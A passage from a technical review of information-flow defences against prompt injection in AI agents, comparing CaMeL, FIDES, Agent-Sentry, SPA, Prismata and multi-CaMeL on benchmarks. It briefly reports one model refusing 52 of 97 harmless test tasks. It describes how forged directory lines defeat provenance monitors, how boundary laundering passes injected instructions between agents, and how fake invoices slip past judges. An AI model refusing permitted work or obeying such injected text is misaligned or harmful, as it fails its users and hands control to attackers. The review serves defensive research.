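Kravchenko and colleagues tested their own system, APPA, and two implementations of FIDES on AgentThreatBench, a newer benchmark. Under a set of prompts they call "chaos", between 5.0% and 30.8% of attacks succeeded against the FIDES versions, depending on the version and the model. None of 720 attacks succeeded against APPA. Under these prompts, APPA completed 69% to 77% of tasks without a successful attack, and one of the FIDES versions completed 36% to 45%.

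They say these results apply to the configurations they tested, not to every possible FIDES policy. On their second benchmark, which simulates office work, the FIDES policies lacked rules the tasks called for, such as sending a file only to one exact recipient or doing something only once. Although someone could have written such rules, the tests show that FIDES's result of zero successful attacks on AgentDojo depends on how well the policies fit the attacks.

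### Later tests of CaMeL, and Randori

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) gives CaMeL's reported utility as 77%. Researchers who have since run CaMeL themselves report much lower figures.

Garby and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each task three times, and compared it with Randori, their own agent. Without an attack, the agents completed these shares of tasks:

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
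|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | – | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | – | 37.5% |
| Randori | 75.0% | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori without endorsement | – | 62.5% | 54.2% |

With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are roughly 20 to 27 points either way. The drop when CaMeL's policies are turned on is more certain than these margins suggest, because the tasks are the same with and without the policies.

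The basic planner also scored 37.5%, or six tasks out of sixteen, in Banking under FIDES's policies with both GPT-4o and o1. Girrens and Wang found that AgentDojo marks five banking tasks as complete when the agent does nothing. An agent that refused every request could therefore score 31%, so 37.5% may represent very little useful work.

Low scores also occur outside Banking. Garby and colleagues cite a test by the developers of TypeGuard, a defence written in the programming language Haskell. In that test, CaMeL completed 7 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies on. TypeGuard completed 8 with its policies on and 15 with them off. Its developers say many of the tasks need data flows that no secure policy would allow.

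Randori resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. Both failures occurred with GPT-5.2 on the same pairing of user task and attack, in which the user asks the agent to make a payment described in a text file whose contents the attacker has replaced.

Most of the 1,296 runs were easy to defend. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 pairings of task and attack by whether the attack needs a tool or file that a program written for the user's task would never use. In 97 pairings it does, so fixing the plan in advance is generally enough to stop the attack. The other 47 pairings account for 423 runs, and their failure rate of 2 in 423 is a better measure of what Randori's flow checks and endorsements achieved.

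Even on those harder pairings, CaMeL with its policies off lost only 3 of 282 runs. The policies stopped those attacks too, but at a cost of nearly half the completed tasks, much as SPA's flow checks bought a small measured gain in security with a large loss of utility. (Some of CaMeL's attacked runs did not finish, and the paper leaves them out.)

CaMeL without policies also failed in two runs of the pairings that should have been easy. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner could not know what the file would say, so it wrote a program that matched each instruction to a tool and called it. Although the plan was fixed in advance, whoever wrote the file could choose which tools it called.

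Randori's advantage over CaMeL comes partly from looser rules. It uses a subset of CaMeL's policies, and its planner may endorse untrusted values before the program reads them. Without endorsement, its task completion rate fell by 10 to 13 points, and it blocked the altered payment file. It still completed more tasks than CaMeL with policies on, so endorsement explains only part of the difference. Randori was also at a disadvantage because its models had to write in a language that was new to them, while CaMeL's wrote Python.

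### Agent-Sentry

Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, report an even lower score for CaMeL, 31.0%. Their own system does not use fixed labels and flow rules. It records where each argument of a tool call came from and compares the call with what the agent did in earlier, legitimate runs. The check has three layers:

1. A classifier looks at the order of the tool calls and the sources of their arguments. It allows the action, blocks it or marks it as uncertain. One version of the classifier is a machine-learning model, and the other uses rules found by searching through earlier runs.
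2. An allowlist lets an uncertain action through if its sensitive values, such as account numbers, are familiar and come from trusted sources.
3. A separate language model judges what is left by comparing the action with the user's request.

The record of sources is less reliable than the labels in FIDES or CaMeL, because the agent's own model reports where each value came from. Agent-Sentry checks some of these reports against the text of the sources, but Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that this only reduces the dependence on the model.

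They summarise the comparison as 95.1% utility for Agent-Sentry against 31.0% for CaMeL, with 94.3% of attacks blocked against 99.3%, and 4.3 seconds per run against 26.6. Those figures for Agent-Sentry come from two different versions:

| System | Utility | Attacks blocked | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry, rules, tested on the runs it learned from | 95.1% | 94.3% | 5.46 |
| Agent-Sentry, rules, tested on new runs | 87.1% | 93.2% | 5.46 |
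| Agent-Sentry, machine learning, tested on new runs | 69.1% | 91.2% | 4.30 |
| CaMeL | 31.0% | 99.3% | 26.60 |

The 87.1% is the better estimate. Sequeira and Iqbal argue that testing the rules on the runs they came from is fair, because CaMeL's policies also take account of all the benchmark's tools and data, but knowing which tools exist gives a developer much less information than seeing the test runs.

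The utility column also measures different things for Agent-Sentry and CaMeL. Agent-Sentry's figure is the share of recorded harmless runs that it would have allowed. An undefended agent had completed the task in every one of those runs, so a system that allowed everything would score 100%. CaMeL had to complete the tasks itself, using the small model GPT-4o-mini. Some of the recorded runs came from Qwen 3.5 because GPT-4o-mini had failed, so CaMeL apparently had to attempt tasks that its model could not do even without a defence.

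Two results for Progent, which checks tool calls against written rules, suggest how much replaying recorded runs can raise a utility score. Sequeira and Iqbal report 93.7% utility with replay. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* quotes 76.3% from Progent's own evaluation on AgentDojo, in which the agent had to do the tasks. The two sets of tasks are not identical, so replay may not account for the whole difference.

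The choice of tasks also put CaMeL at a disadvantage. Three of the seven suites come from AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks on which CaMeL's reported utility is 0%. If it also scored zero on those three suites here, its 31.0% average across all seven would imply an average of about 54% on the four AgentDojo suites.

CaMeL is probably slow, because it has one model write a program and another read the data. But the overhead depends heavily on the design, as the gap in token use between the two versions of Foerster and colleagues' computer-use agent shows.

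The scores do not show a difference that matters more to someone paying invoices. Sequeira and Iqbal say their judge will not reliably block a fake invoice that looks just like a real one except for the attacker's account number. A CaMeL policy that requires a trusted recipient would block the payment however convincing the invoice looked.

### Why CaMeL's scores differ so much

The reported 77%, the 37.5% on banking tasks and the 31.0% across seven suites can all be correct because they come from different models and tasks. In the banking tests, changing the policy setting alone nearly halved the score. Garby and colleagues warn that, for reasons like these, numbers from different papers are only indicative.

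The people running the tests were also comparing systems of their own, which could bias the results even without bad faith. Researchers know their own system better and usually put more time into making it work than they put into a rival's. Costa and colleagues, for example, adjusted their planners' system prompts by hand, using the Workspace tasks and GPT-4o. The figures would be more reliable if an independent group ran several systems with the same current model and let each system's developers write its policies.

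### What the benchmarks leave out

AgentDojo's requests are probably harder for these systems than everyday ones. Sequeira and Iqbal point out that its requests leave all the sensitive details to an untrusted source, as in "read payments.txt and pay the bill". A real user might type the account number and have the agent read only the amount from the file. A policy that requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted amount would then allow the payment, if the system labels each argument separately. The benchmark contains too few such requests to show how useful separate labels would be.

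The attackers in these tests are weaker than real ones. None was *adaptive*, meaning that none studied the particular defence and kept changing the attack until something worked. Costa and colleagues used one fixed form of attack. Sequeira and Iqbal tried three wordings of the injection, but the choice of wording made almost no difference to the share Agent-Sentry blocked.

Adaptive attacks matter little for some parts of FIDES and CaMeL, because no wording can affect a planner that never sees the text. An adaptive attacker would concentrate on the decisions that still depend on a model, such as the quarantined model's answers. For example, Foerster and colleagues set their strongest screen check to favour security even if it raised many false alarms, but carefully altered pixels in an advertisement still got past it.

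The attacker could also look for gaps in the policies. FIDES's rule for messages blocks untrusted links, so an attacker who knew the rule would write a false announcement without a link, perhaps giving a phone number to call.

Neither FIDES nor Agent-Sentry is designed to stop *text-only manipulation*, in which planted text changes what the agent tells its user without causing a forbidden tool call. The agent might summarise an email wrongly or include a phishing link in its answer. The user may then cause the harm themselves, for instance by paying through the link.

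AgentDojo measures this kind of attack poorly. In one of its travel attacks, the scorer checks the agent's answer for particular words. The one success against Odersky and colleagues' system, TACIT, counted only because TACIT quoted reviews containing the name of the attacker's hotel. Quoting probably also explains the 14 successes AgentDojo counted against the variable passing planner, all in Travel. That planner does not read the reviews, so it cannot summarise them and can only show the user the originals.

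The scorer can also miss a successful attack. If an injection made the agent leave every bad review out of a summary, the user would be misled, but the summary would contain no suspicious phrase for the scorer to detect.

Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL, FIDES, Randori and TACIT all had trouble with the quoted hotel reviews, the altered payment file, or both. They take this as a sign that the limit lies in information-flow control itself rather than in any one design. That seems right for the reviews, where the policy permits the flow. The payment file is less clear, because a strict policy does stop that attack, but it also blocks every genuine payment of the same kind. The similar results are also weaker evidence than they appear, because all four systems were tested on these cases in the same benchmark.

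## Labelling sources, writing policies and running the system

The benchmark tests compared systems whose tools already had labels and policies. Someone protecting a real agent has to supply both, starting with labels for the data each tool returns.

### Labelling what a tool returns

An ordinary mail tool returns text without labels. A developer can add them with a *wrapper*, a function that calls the tool, attaches labels to its result and passes the labelled result to the agent. One label for a whole email would waste information, because different people control its parts:

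| Field | Who controls it | Integrity label |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's address | The sender, though the mail server can check the domain | Trusted, if the check succeeded |
| Time of arrival | The user's mail server | Trusted |
| Subject and body | Anyone who can send the user mail | Untrusted |

The check on the sender uses DMARC, a standard that lets a receiving server detect mail with a forged sender domain. Costa and colleagues suggest labelling authenticated addresses and system timestamps as trusted. But a trusted address doesn't show that the message is safe. An attacker who registers a domain that looks like Acme's will pass the check, and so will one who has broken into Acme's real mailbox. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that authentication establishes where data came from and should not automatically make it trusted. A policy can still compare the address with the one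 Acme has used before.

To label emails for confidentiality, Costa and colleagues treated the sender and recipients as the permitted readers. This is a guess, and the label is stricter than necessary if someone has shared the email more widely.

Some wrappers handle a single tool, and others work with many, such as one that applies a labelling function to every item in a list. The wrappers attach labels when a tool reads the data, so nobody has to label the stored data in advance. Each piece of text, number, list item and field gets its own label, but the labelling stops after one level, so fields nested inside another field all share one label. No AgentDojo task needed more detail, but an event in a real calendar might contain a guest list with each guest's address and a note the guest wrote. With a single label for the list, one stranger's note would make every address untrusted.

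They avoided most of these decisions in AgentDojo by marking a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has to work out who could have written each field. Costa and colleagues mention the shortcut of giving documents a default label and upgrading those that pass a prompt injection detector, but they warn that relying on detectors can weaken the guarantees. A detector would also miss a false invoice that contains no instructions.

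Labels also have to be passed between programs. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Microsoft puts labels in the metadata of each MCP message.

Most MCP servers do not send labels yet. Microsoft has released a gateway that sits between the agent and such a server and adds them. For each tool, a developer has to describe the structure of its results, write a Python function that computes the result's labels from those of the arguments, and write or choose a policy. To save this work, a program can infer cautious labels from the short annotations that MCP tools may already carry. It assumes every argument may end up in the result. It marks results from tools that contact the outside world as untrusted, and results from tools that require a login as private. These labels will often be too strict, and they are reliable only if whoever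 wrote the annotations can be trusted.

### Forged provenance

A wrapper keeps its labels outside the text, so an attacker who writes an email cannot change them. Some systems instead infer provenance from the record of a run, which contains text that attackers wrote.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, show how this can fail. They replayed recorded AgentDojo runs through monitors that check a log against rules about earlier events. One rule for banking flags a payment to any payee *p* who has not appeared earlier in the account data as a sender or recipient:

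transfer(p) ∧ ¬⧫ known_payee(p),

where ⧫ means "at some earlier point". In recorded runs with GPT-4o, this rule flagged 70.0% of successful banking attacks and 6 of 25 harmless runs. A simpler rule that flagged every transfer caught 79.2% of the attacks but also flagged 11 of the harmless runs.

They then added one line naming the attacker's account to the text that the monitor reads. When the line looked like a directory entry, or like an entry quoted in a forwarded message, 94.0% of the 403 flagged attacks got past the monitor. The same method defeated a similar rule about email recipients in 99.0% of 203 cases. A plain sentence containing the account number had no effect. The attack works because the monitor treats the attacker's text as account data, so it does not need to fool a language model.

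Planted lines also arrive in tool results, so accepting payees only from tool results does not block them. Kekatos and colleagues accept a payee only from the answer to a lookup the agent itself made. None of the planted lines answered such a lookup, so they all stopped working. The new rule still flagged exactly as many attacks and harmless runs as the old one. The two rules also gave the same results on runs without planted lines, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the old rule's weakness.

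The repair does not protect against an attacker who can forge a lookup or take over the tool that answers it. It also depends on what counts as a lookup. Opening the inbox is also a request by the agent, and the result can contain a stranger's email, so the system still has to know which tools and fields are reliable for identifying a legitimate payee. Even the bank's own records are not always enough, because someone who sends the user one cent becomes a genuine sender in the transaction history, and the rule would then treat that person as known. A supplier register that only the company can edit would be safer.

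Kekatos and colleagues propose further conditions, such as requiring that a contact existed before the session began and that an approval names the exact payee and amount. They could not test these on AgentDojo, whose 6,899 recorded GPT-4o runs contain no timestamps or approvals. They suggest that benchmarks record twelve fields for every event, including the time, the session, any approval and how much the source is trusted.

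### Labelling parts of a web page

An email tool returns named fields, but a web page mixes the site's own menus with reviews and advertisements. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels pages without help from the site's developers.

A browser represents a page as a tree of nested elements, so every button has a path leading to it from the top of the page. Prismata uses these paths to limit what its labelling models read:

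1. For each button, link or form field, a model sees only the user's task and the path to that element, and decides whether the task requires it.
2. Another check moves down each path one element at a time and labels who controls the content: the site's developer, another user, a marketplace seller or an outside party such as an advertiser. It labels each element before looking inside. If it reaches a heading such as "Reviews", it marks everything below as user content without reading it.
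3. A separate model, which sees the task but not the page, decides which of these kinds of content the agent needs.
4. Ordinary code removes unneeded content and makes other untrusted content read-only. If the first two checks disagree about an element, the code uses the stricter result. It also rejects any action on a blocked element.

The second step is based on Biba's integrity rules. A label lower in the tree can never be more trusted than the one above it, so nothing in a review can get it labelled as part of the site's menu.

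Suppose a user asks the agent to order a bow tie, and a product review contains an instruction to reset the user's password. The path to the account settings does not pass through the review. The model that judges the settings button therefore never reads the attack, and it can disable the button as unnecessary for the task.

The method is weakest when untrusted text is on the path to a button and nothing above it indicates who wrote it. Villa and colleagues searched 5,664 saved pages for such cases, using language models to identify untrusted content. Of the 90,408 pieces they found, 1,086 had something clickable or fillable beneath them, and 94 of those had nothing above them to indicate who wrote them. Most of the 94 were ordinary links, which should not change anything on a well-built site. The other 15 were serious. These low figures count places on existing pages, but an attacker can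 choose where to post and needs only one such place on a popular site.

Villa and colleagues tested Prismata with GPT-5.4-mini against three kinds of malicious pop-up on WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of shops, forums and other sites. On average, Prismata reduced the attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7% and raised task completion under attack from 4.5% to 23.0%. Without attacks, completion fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. Few tasks need pop-ups, so they are probably easier to handle than reviews. When a task requires reading reviews, the agent still sees them, and a fake one could affect which product it buys. Villa and colleagues exclude this kind of manipulation. Prismata also handles only text, so it does not protect an agent that looks at images.

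To check the models' labels, an expert labelled 20 pages, spending about an hour on each. For every model tested, the expert would also have allowed more than 93% of the elements that the model's labels let through. GPT-5.4-nano had the highest agreement, at 98.7%, but its labels also removed about 17% of the elements that the expert would have allowed. Villa and colleagues point out that an average over many elements can hide one mistake on an important button.

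### Writing the policies

Labels have no effect until policies use them. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues covered 27 tools with three policies. They gave 21 of the tools the simplest policy, which requires a trusted context. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses a similar division. Sorting tools into a few classes is much less work than writing a rule for each tool.

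Deciding which rule applies to each action still takes judgment. In Costa and colleagues' list, creating a file requires a trusted context, but appending to one falls under the looser rule for messages. If a later task pays whatever bills a file lists, adding a line to that file can do as much damage as creating it, unless the system records that the file is now untrusted.

No one person has all the knowledge a policy needs. A tool's developer knows what the tool can do, the company using it knows who may read which data, and the user knows what the current task requires. In Microsoft's design, an MCP server can publish a policy alongside each tool, written in Rego, an existing policy language. The agent's program evaluates this policy before every call. The policy can query the server for current facts, such as who belongs to a chat channel, so its author does not need to know them in advance.

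A policy written for one system usually won't work in another. CaMeL's policies are Python functions, CaMeLoT's are logical formulas, and SPA sets limits for each tool. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) suggests standardising benchmark policies with an existing information-flow library such as LIO, but leaves this for future work. A shared set of policies would also make published comparisons fairer.

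Very general policies are easier to reuse but less precise. Kekatos and colleagues wrote five that apply to any agent. Each requires prior approval for one class of risky action, such as deleting data or making a payment. Together they flagged 70.1% of successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, a benchmark whose attacks split harmful requests into steps that each look harmless. But they also flagged 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs, and 79.2% of those in its Banking suite.

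The AgentDojo rates are so high because the runs contain no approvals, which means the rules flag every risky action they detect. The rules would probably be more useful with an agent that checks with its user. In τ-bench, a customer service benchmark whose agents must get confirmation before changing anything, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs included the user's explicit permission before the change.

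### Missing, wrong and automatically written policies

The effect of a missing label or policy depends on the system's default. Microsoft's sample Rego policy refuses the call by default. Kravchenko and colleagues built their system, APPA, so that a company can add labels gradually. A tool without labels returns data marked "unknown", which the agent can use in harmless steps. If that data reaches a tool with a security requirement, APPA looks for a function that the company has registered to assign a label. A preset ceiling limits how permissive that label can be. If no such function exists or it fails, APPA blocks the call.

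Gradual labelling helps with missing labels but not with wrong ones. APPA's proof that it is safe assumes that every registered function assigns a label at least as strict as the correct one.

Language models can draft policies. In *Environment Steering* (2026), a model receives the agent's instructions, the form of the user's request, a description of the tools and their data, and a few example policies. For a request to summarise a patient's recent visit, the model wrote two rules for the final answer, one that checks the answer against a blacklist and another that forbids mentioning other patients. The researchers generated policies for ten tasks, corrected them by hand, and used some as examples when generating the rest, which they also checked by hand. They acknowledge that some policies may still be too strict, too loose or missing, but report that the set improved both safety and task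 completion.

A model that drafts policies before the agent reads any outside data cannot receive instructions from an email or web page, though it could still misunderstand the task. Prismata's third step relies on the same precaution.

Testing can find some of the remaining errors. Microsoft's software has a *dry run* mode, which tracks labels but blocks nothing. It shows developers which ordinary tasks a policy would have stopped, so they can find policies that are too strict. Finding policies that are too lenient requires simulated attacks, including attacks that change a value without giving the agent an instruction.

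### What it costs to run

Separating the planner from the data adds model calls. In the invoice example, a basic planner could read the email, pay and post the summary in three tool calls. The FIDES plan needed six, because the planner had to query the quarantined model separately for the account number, the amount and the summary. Each extra step adds delay and uses more tokens. Costa and colleagues did not try to make FIDES efficient, but they suggest combining several questions into one query and running independent tool calls in parallel.

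Hiding data can also save tokens, because long documents stay out of the planner's history. The quarantined model can be smaller and cheaper than the planner. Whether these savings offset the cost of the extra calls depends on the task.

Villa and colleagues measured how much time and money labelling web pages adds. Over 20 tasks, the total time spent on model requests rose from 1,650 seconds to about 4,130, though the user's wait would grow by less because Prismata runs many requests at once. The cost of the models rose from $1.11 to $1.62. It would have risen to about $4.55 if Prismata did not store and reuse earlier work. Many labels remain valid from one page to the next because pages on the same site often share a layout.

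CaMeL does not return to the planner after every tool call, but it was slow in Sequeira and Iqbal's tests. It also needs its own interpreter, which someone has to maintain and check for leaks like those Garby and colleagues found.

Planners need instructions for working with hidden values. The FIDES instructions explain how variable names work, forbid inventing new ones and tell the planner to ask the quarantined model only one thing at a time. A stronger model handles variables better, but a planner can also fail because it lacks information about the hidden data. In one AgentDojo task, FIDES failed to return the right password reset link from the user's mailbox because its planner could not tell trusted senders from untrusted ones. Costa and colleagues suggest letting planners see labels and policies. Kravchenko and colleagues say that Prudentia, a later system built on FIDES, does this.

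Failures are also harder to investigate. The planner's history might show that it sent `#query_llm_0` to the payment tool, but not whether that variable held an account number or an apology from the quarantined model. A developer can look up the stored value, but any log that includes such values needs the same protection as the original email.

### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft announced a version of FIDES for its Agent Framework, a library for building agents. It gives each item in a tool's result an integrity level (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality level (public, private or "user identity"). "User identity" is the strictest level and is for data such as personal details and passwords. A developer can label items individually or set one integrity level for everything a tool returns.

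Before each tool call, the software compares the context label with the tool's settings. One setting determines whether the tool can run in an untrusted context, and another limits how confidential the context can be. Both apply to the whole call, so developers can't use them to set different requirements for different arguments.

Microsoft's documentation lists these defaults:

| Setting | Default |
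|---|---|
| Untrusted tool results | Hidden from the planner behind variable names |
| Calls that break a policy | Blocked; the developer can choose to ask the user instead |
| Log of blocked calls | On |
| Quarantined model | None; queries return placeholder text until the developer supplies a model |
| Tool results without labels | Untrusted and public |

Microsoft gives conflicting accounts of the last default. According to the announcement, the software treats results from a tool the developer forgot to label as trusted and public. The documentation gives the safer default in the table, but also describes a rule that unlabelled results take the combined label of the tool's inputs. Under that rule, a mail tool given the trusted input "Acme" could return an attacker's email as trusted. Developers should test which default their installed version applies.

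In both accounts, unlabelled results are public by default. This default fails closed only for integrity, although the documentation describes it simply as failing closed. If a developer forgets to label a payroll tool, the salaries it returns count as public, and the confidentiality check would let the agent post them on a public page.

Microsoft calls the release experimental and lists several limits. Besides the spread of restrictive labels, these include approval prompts that give the user little detail and a quarantined model that answers one question at a time without tools. The documentation covers only Python, but Microsoft says a .NET version is coming soon.

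### Adoption in other products

A sponsored article in SC Media from August 2026, written by an employee of the security company Sophos, claims that no mainstream "agent harness" has adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM pattern. Its examples are Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. The claim is compatible with Microsoft's release, because a harness is a finished program that runs a model as an agent, while Microsoft's Agent Framework is a kit for building one. Developers can build an agent that hides untrusted data from its planner, but according to the article, users of these products do not get one.

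The article does not explain how its author checked the products, and Sophos sells security software. But Microsoft's description of GitHub Copilot CLI fits the claim. The program's experimental context label is coarse, and it enforces policies only for selected tools from GitHub's server. Microsoft also reports that GitHub's agentic workflows, a separate product, use similar labels. Microsoft plans to propose adding labels and policies to MCP, which would let other companies' tools supply them.

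For now, the article recommends measures that do not track data, such as running agents in sandboxes and keeping passwords out of their reach. These limit the damage from a hijacked agent, but according to the article, a sandbox does not prevent misuse of tools the agent needs for its job, such as the payment tool in the invoice example.

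## Keeping labels across sessions, agents and databases

A label protects a value only while some program keeps the two together. Suppose that on Monday the user asks the agent to find Acme's emailed invoice and keep the details, and on Tuesday says, "Pay the invoice we discussed yesterday." If the agent saved the account number in a plain text file, the label was lost. On Tuesday the agent reads the number from the user's own notes, and a system that trusts those notes allows the payment. An attacker who put a false number in the email then gets the money, even though the program labelled the email correctly on Monday and the payment policy is sound.

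Labels can disappear in the same way when one agent passes a value to another, when a database combines it with other data, or when a script copies it into a file.

### A memory that keeps the label

The Monday and Tuesday requests come from Girrens and Wang, who distinguish two kinds of delayed attack. In a delayed planning attack, a later planner reads a stored instruction and follows it. In a delayed execution attack, the planner never reads the stored data, but a false value in that data becomes a tool argument.

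Their system, SPA, splits every saved result into three parts:

| Part | For Acme's account number | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The number itself | The interpreter, while a plan runs |
| Label | Private, untrusted | The plan checker |
| Description | What the result means, its format, and the request that produced it | The planner |

The parts work together like this:

1. On Monday, the planner writes a note for each tool call and each query to the quarantined model, saying why the plan needs it and what the result will mean. No email has arrived yet, so its text cannot affect the note.
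2. After the plan runs, SPA saves each result with its note and the label that the plan checker computed.
3. On Tuesday, the planner sees the descriptions but not the values or labels. It finds the one for Acme's account number and adds a `retrieve` step to the new plan.
4. The checker restores the saved label. If α is the stored item and Σ_λ(α) its label, the variable *x* that receives it gets

λ(x) = Σ_λ(α) ⊔ pc.

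5. The payment tool requires trusted input, so the checker rejects the plan.

SPA therefore treats Tuesday's payment as it would have treated the same payment on Monday. It also blocks payment of a genuine invoice on both days, because it has no form of endorsement.

*PerMIT* (2026), another memory design that hides stored values from the planner, lets the user create a trusted copy of an untrusted entry. It shows the user the entry, and if the user confirms it, PerMIT saves the exact text on the screen as a new trusted entry and leaves the original unchanged. A user who knows Acme's account number could confirm it once and use the trusted copy for later invoices.

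SPA's descriptions can be wrong because they are based on what the planner expected a step to produce. If the quarantined model returned another company's number on Monday, the description would still identify it as Acme's.

### AgentDojo-MQ

AgentDojo resets the agent after every task, so it cannot test memory. Girrens and Wang turned its 97 user tasks into AgentDojo-MQ, in which each task takes two to five requests. They identified by hand which steps depend on which earlier results, split the tasks with fixed code, and used GPT-5.4 to word the requests. In one example, the user first asks about a networking event in the calendar and later asks for the invitees' email addresses. The attacker's text is in place from the start, and the score depends on the state after the last request.

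| What later planners see | Flow checks | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate | Stored results reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values | off | 65.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| Descriptions only | off | 62.5% | 0.3% | 95.4% |
| Descriptions only | on | 35.3% | 0.2% | 89.9% |

The last column covers only cases in which an earlier request had stored the result a later one needed. In 17% to 19% of cases there was nothing to reuse. If those count as misses, the rates for the two versions with descriptions fall to 80.1% and 73.4%.

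Hiding the stored values lowered utility by only about 3 percentage points, so a description is usually enough for the planner to find what it needs. But the effect varied between suites. Showing the values raised the number of completed tasks from 9 to 13 out of 16 in Banking, but lowered it from 14 to 10 out of 20 in Travel. The flow checks lowered utility by 27 points, for the same reason as with single requests.

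The attack success rate of 0.2% corresponds to two of the 949 attacked runs. In both, SPA had already rejected the plan and AgentDojo counted a success anyway, so no attack got past the flow checks. But this is weak evidence about delayed attacks, because the benchmark's injected text consists of instructions to act immediately and rarely turns into a later plan, even when later planners can read it. Girrens and Wang say that the attack barely tests delayed injection and call for attacks designed for memory. Such an attack could be an instruction to act once the user mentions a payment, or a false account number with no instruction.

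### What else a labelled memory needs

SPA can label each saved result precisely because its plan specifies the data that every step uses. Many agents instead have a model condense a conversation into a few memories, and the system must then work out which sources each memory came from. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes two options. The safe one gives every memory the context label of its session, so a single web page can make them all untrusted. The other labels each memory by the passages that support it, which is far more usable, but an attacker can write text that obscures the boundaries between sources, and a memory may then get too permissive a label. AgentKernel accepts this risk and relies on separate operating-system limits to restrict what a wrongly labelled memory can cause.

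The labels also need protection from tampering. NeuroTaint, described earlier, saves labels with an agent's memories, but *MemLineage* (2026) points out that NeuroTaint does not protect them cryptographically. Anyone who can write to the memory store could change "untrusted" to "trusted".

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that this kind of protection shows whether an entry has changed, but not whether it was harmful to begin with. The paper recommends that agent memories, like databases, have version histories, expiry dates and a way to return to an earlier state. However, no method yet guarantees that deleting a harmful entry removes its influence. If the user discovers on Wednesday that Acme's invoice was false, the agent may already have used it in a spending summary and a budget. A provenance record would at least help to find the affected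 summary and budget.

### Passing values between agents

Developers often split work between a main agent, called an orchestrator, and specialised agents that it calls as tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that such a system is not safe even when every agent in it runs CaMeL.

They built one with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to go to Julie on Slack, and an instruction hidden in the database asked for the data to go to an outside email address. The attack went through these steps:

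1. The database agent fetched the records. Its planner had already written its program and never saw them.
2. The orchestrator received the records as a variable and had a quarantined model summarise them. Its planner did not see them either.
3. The orchestrator's program inserted the summary into a sentence, "Send this summary to Julie via Slack", and sent the sentence to the notification agent.
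4. The notification agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request. Its planner read the hidden instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the data to the attacker.

CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, but here the notification agent's "user" was another program that had pasted in a stranger's text. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. They also prove that in any system of at least two agents where one tool returns untrusted data, at least one request leads to this problem, assuming that a user can ask an agent to pass the result of any tool to any other. Running CaMeL in each agent still stops attacks that need to change the plan of the agent that first reads the data.

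Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each call to another agent two separate parts. For the invoice, a call might be:

```
payments_agent(
    message="Pay the given amount to the given account.",
    variables={"account": account, "amount": amount},
)
```

The receiving planner sees only `message`, not the variables, although its program can fetch them while it runs. The interpreter refuses any call whose message depends on a tool's output, even a trusted tool's. It also passes on each variable's sources and permitted readers, so the payments agent could apply a policy to the account number and find that it came from an email.

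### Results on MultiAgentDojo

To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the tools in each AgentDojo suite between two to four agents and added an orchestrator. The user tasks and attacks in this version, MultiAgentDojo, are the same as before. Without CaMeL, the division hardly affected difficulty. (The paper gives average scores of 71.0% before and 71.7% after, but its figures for the five models average about 68% in both cases.)

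Each cell in this table gives the result without CaMeL, with CaMeL in each agent, and with multi-CaMeL:

| Model | Attack success rate (%) | Tasks completed, no attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 69.1 / 53.6 / 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 86.6 / 73.2 / 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 / 0.5 / 0.0 | 78.4 / 38.1 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 / 0.4 / 0.0 | 76.3 / 42.3 / 26.8 |
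| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 27.8 / 13.4 / 7.2 |

Averaged over the models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is about nine of 4,745 runs, all cases of boundary laundering. The injected text was not written to exploit the boundary, so an attacker who knew how the agents were connected would probably succeed more often against separate CaMeL agents.

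The paper calls the further drop in scores from multi-CaMeL modest. That fits Fable 5, which lost 1 point compared with separate CaMeL agents, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 13 and 15 points. Fable 5's scores are also low for an unrelated reason: it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised a security test. On the other 45 tasks, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment, multi-CaMeL lowered scores by an average of 3 points more than separate CaMeL agents, which had already lowered them by 22.

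Most failures came from fixing the plan before seeing any data. Sometimes a specialised agent could not find the requested data and returned similar data, such as readings for different dates, and the orchestrator's program carried on with the wrong data.

In one run that the paper presents as a success, the user asked the agent to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. With multi-CaMeL, the attack failed and both people received messages. But the orchestrator's planner had written the feedback into its program before fetching either site, so it praised a "clean design" it had no information about.

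All these experiments ran without policies on tool arguments, so they test only control flow, and a false account number would have passed through every version. Multi-CaMeL also inherits the CaMeL interpreter's failure to track some implicit flows, so a value that depends on tool output might be treated as independent of it and get into a message. The design covers only agents arranged in a tree, where each has one parent. Agents that share a memory or send messages in both directions would need further rules.

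### Tracking rows inside a database

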